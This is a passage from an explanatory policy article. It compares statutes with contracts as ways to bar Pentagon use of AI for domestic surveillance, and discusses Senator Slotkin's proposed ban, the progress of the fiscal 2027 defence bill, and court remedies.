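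Slotkin's wording is also weak because it requires a legal basis to be individual and explainable but doesn't require a judge to approve it. The unit couldn't profile a whole crowd, but its lawyers could justify profiling each organiser by writing a paragraph about them. The ban would apply only to the Pentagon, so it wouldn't stop the FBI or ICE from profiling people.

Such a limit is most likely to become law through the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the AI Guardrails Act in its fiscal 2027 version, according to *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), published by Senator Elissa Slotkin's office. Slotkin voted against the bill anyway because of its cost and the war in Iran. Committees often reword a proposal when they add it to a larger bill, so the Senate version's prohibitions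 may differ from those in her original text.

The Senate bill then stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Democrats blocked it over the handling of the Iran war, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported, and not over AI. The House passed its own version later that month by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026).

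By 13 November the two armed services committees were informally negotiating a final text, according to an opinion article by Ruebner (2026), *Congress Might Sneakily Use Lame Duck*. They don't seem to have published a compromise by early December, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists none. The negotiators can drop Slotkin's provision without a separate vote on it. If Congress doesn't finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the next Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers, will have to start again.

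Supporters of Section 702 hope to revive it through the same bill, so Congress could in a single vote both restrict the Pentagon's use of AI on people in the United States and restore Section 702.

### A statute compared with a contract

Contracts have some advantage over statutes in defining the barred use. A developer and an agency can write terms for one model and one unit, and they can forbid things the law allows, as Anthropic did. A statute has to cover many agencies and future tools, which tempts legislators to use broad phrases. But the tax code shows a statute can be precise too. Statutes are also public, so outsiders can find a loophole before an agency uses it.

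A lawsuit under a statute can also reveal how the government used data. The public knows how many addresses ICE received, and that one employee received them, because the government had to answer questions in court. A regulator such as the EDPS can inspect files without suing anyone. A developer can't compel answers or inspect files unless its contract grants it those powers.

Secret surveillance is hard to challenge in American courts, however. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. The tax plaintiffs could challenge an agreement between two agencies. A protester whom an intelligence unit had profiled with a language model would have nothing comparable to challenge, and would probably never know about the profiling. A statute could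 reduce this problem by requiring audit logs and an outside inspector, or by letting people challenge a programme without proving that it affected them, as German law does.

A court order is a stronger way to stop a barred use than most contractual remedies, but it is slower than a technical block. The Massachusetts court could forbid ICE to use records it already had, whereas a developer suing over a broken licence would usually be awarded damages. The D.C. Circuit also warned that officials who wilfully disclose tax records face "steep civil and criminal consequences". But the passenger-record ruling took more than five years, and a developer that hosts its model can refuse a prompt in seconds.

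The clearest advantage of statutes is who is willing to enforce them. The unions, campaigners and small-business groups that brought the tax cases had no contract with the IRS to lose. A regulator with a protected budget is similarly free to act. Criminal penalties are less dependable because the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute, is part of the same government as the agency.

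A statute also applies whichever model the agency uses. When Anthropic refused to drop its surveillance ban, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. If Congress passed Slotkin's ban, the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by changing suppliers or downloading an open-weight model. The ban would apply even under contracts that allow any lawful use, because the barred monitoring would no longer be lawful.
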